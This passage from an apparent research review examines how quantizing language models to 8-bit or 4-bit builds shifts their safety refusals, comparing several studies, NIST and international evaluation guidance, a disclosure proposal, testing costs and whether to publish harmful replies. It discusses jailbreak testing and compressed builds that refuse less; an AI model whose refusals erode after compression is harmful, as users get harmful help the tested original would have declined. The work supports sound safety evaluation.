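| Kaya | Yes | Counts for each main test | 8-bit builds and exact reruns | One person read 800 replies, all from the forced-start test |
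| Kadadekar | No | Net change only | 8-bit builds of four models | A second language model relabelled 11,470 items; no human labels |
| Hua and colleagues | Yes, for groups of people | Yes | 8-bit builds, but not used to judge the number of flipped answers | A person checked 100 changes and confirmed 64 |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Not applicable | None | Brier score, but without separating calibration from other errors |
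| Cacioli | No | Not applicable | None | Two measures, which ranked the fields differently |

Kaya's study does best, which is partly because its purpose was to separate real shifts from noise. It covers only three small models, however.

The information missing from Kadadekar's paper matters little for the largest falls in refusals, but it matters more for the smaller falls and for the builds that appear safe, for which the paper reports no equivalence tests.

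The paper also shows that a study can satisfy a general checklist without giving intervals for its main result. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asks authors whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Kadadekar answers "Yes", citing an interval for the agreement between two judges and a p-value for an effect inside the models. The paper does report both, but it gives no intervals for its main result, the falls in refusals. A checklist for quantized models should therefore require an interval for the safety change itself.

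### Official guidance

The clearest official request to state a model's precision is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to document which provider served the model and any "known serving details", and names quantization as something that can differ between providers. This advice is not binding, and an evaluator who uses a hosted model may not know its precision.

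The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that quantization, software bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in overall scores. It suggests comparing results on an exploratory set of two to five items with the developer's published scores, but that is far too few items to detect anything short of a broken model. Even a full comparison of capability scores could miss a change in refusals.

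Other parts of the guidance fit quantized models well. Evaluators should check a judge against human labels on a representative sample, and record the prompt template, settings and code version. In a comparison between a quantized model and its original, the sample has to include replies from both. However, the guidance is mainly about capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means the result carries over to real use. A developer who tests a model at 16 bits but releases a 4-bit copy would have trouble demonstrating external validity without also testing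 the copy. Nobody can reproduce a result without knowing the precision at which the model was tested.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced a draft on how to choose tests, run them and report the results, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, so nobody has to state the precision at which they tested a model.

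In another NIST document, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. They illustrate the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Safety testers need the same distinction, because a build's shift on 400 particular jailbreaks matters mainly as an estimate of its shift on other jailbreaks.

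*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the NIST draft most directly relevant to model cards. Its basic template for models has only one required field, which must contain enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described. The field for evaluation results is optional. A company could therefore follow the basic template by identifying its 4-bit copy precisely and reporting no tests, although the draft lets others write stricter versions for particular uses.

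Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters. Quantization changes the parameters, so a quantized copy is a different model under this definition, and documentation for the original doesn't identify it. But the definition leaves out the surrounding software, so a complete entry under their template could still omit the program that ran the model.

### Ferrara's proposal

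Ferrara argues in the online magazine *Tech Policy Press* that naming the deployed configuration should be compulsory, and calls this "a small, cheap, and specific ask". An evaluation is valid only for the version that the evaluator ran. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, yet a developer can test a model at full precision and release a much smaller copy. A certificate that doesn't state the precision may then describe a model that users don't have.

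Builds of one model can differ from each other, so a user needs to know which one the evaluator tested, even if quantization has no effect on safety on average. A user who knows the tested configuration can spot a mismatch with the released model, but can't tell from it how the released model behaves. Ferrara therefore also wants developers to re-evaluate quantized builds, using open-ended questions in several languages.

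A change after quantization can be attributed to compression alone only if the software and chat template stay the same. Ferrara's description of quantization as an unusually clean experiment holds only under that condition, which is another reason to report the whole configuration and not just the number of bits.

Ferrara writes that precision labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14", which is probably a mistake. If that were true, a build labelled 4-bit would have at most about 1.3 bits per weight. The figures look more like the compression ratios themselves, since shrinking a 16-bit model by those factors gives about 5.3 and 1.1 bits per weight. The llama.cpp labels can overstate compression, since a Q2_K build can have more than 3 bits per weight. Either way, a model card should give the measured bits per weight and not rely on the label.

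### Cost and the number of builds

Such testing is practical on an ordinary laptop or small desktop computer. Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one such machine, with an Apple M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. That total covers building, running and judging all the models, including the control builds that a model card doesn't need, but not the time spent developing the experiments.

We can estimate the time and cost of a single entry from Kadadekar's figures. Generating 48,603 replies took about 35 hours on a graphics processor, and judging 21,096 took about 15, so each step handled about 1,400 replies an hour. A tester who ran 400 harmful and 200 harmless prompts on the original, an 8-bit build and a 4-bit build would get 1,800 replies. Generating and judging them would take about 2.6 hours and cost about $2 at the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid to rent a processor for the larger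 models. If 18% of labels change, the 400 harmful prompts are enough to detect a shift of about 6 percentage points.

These figures are for models of up to 7 billion parameters and would be higher for larger models. For a small model, human reading is likely to be the larger expense. At half a minute per reply, reading 100 replies each from the original and the 4-bit build would take an hour and forty minutes. A tester who can't do this should at least report the counts and the configuration, which take almost no effort to record.

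The number of builds is a harder problem, because anyone can quantize an open model and nobody will test every copy. A rule requiring a full evaluation of each one would either go unenforced or discourage hobbyists from sharing their work.

Much of the work can be shared, though. The original model's developer could publish the prompts, the chat template, the original's labels and the results of an 8-bit build. Someone who makes a new 4-bit copy would then need to run only that copy, which means 600 replies instead of 1,800 in the example above. For a fair comparison, they would have to use the same program and judge as the developer. One test also covers every download of an identical file, which users can confirm by comparing hashes.

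Testing could start with the most downloaded builds. The others could carry a statement that nobody has tested their refusals, which would be more accurate than implying that the original model's results apply to them.

### Publishing the replies

The strongest objection to publishing everything is that safety tests produce harmful text. Kaya published the code and every label but withheld the replies, which researchers can request. Kadadekar also keeps harmful replies private and describes a package of scores and summary results. A reader who has only the labels can check the arithmetic but not whether the judge labelled the replies correctly.

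This secrecy also slows research on refusals. Kadadekar looked for public collections of raw refusals from several compressed copies of one model answering the same prompts, and found none. The nearest substitute, from the JailbreakBench project, pairs two different models. One refused 79 of 100 prompts, each time with the same opening words, and the other refused none, so the collection couldn't be used to study how quantization changes the wording of refusals.

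Replies to harmless prompts are usually safe to publish in full, and they are enough to check the labels for over-refusal. Clear refusals of harmful prompts are also mostly safe to publish, and would fill the gap that Kadadekar found. But outside researchers can't use clear refusals alone to measure how often a detector misses unclear ones or mistakes compliance for refusal, so they would still need access to a random sample of all the replies.

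Withholding replies from small open models may also prevent less harm than it seems to. Kaya's set-up reproduced its own replies exactly, so anyone with the same weights, prompts and software can probably regenerate them, including people with bad intentions. If the report describes the build and its set-up exactly, other researchers can regenerate the replies to check the labels without anyone publishing harmful text.
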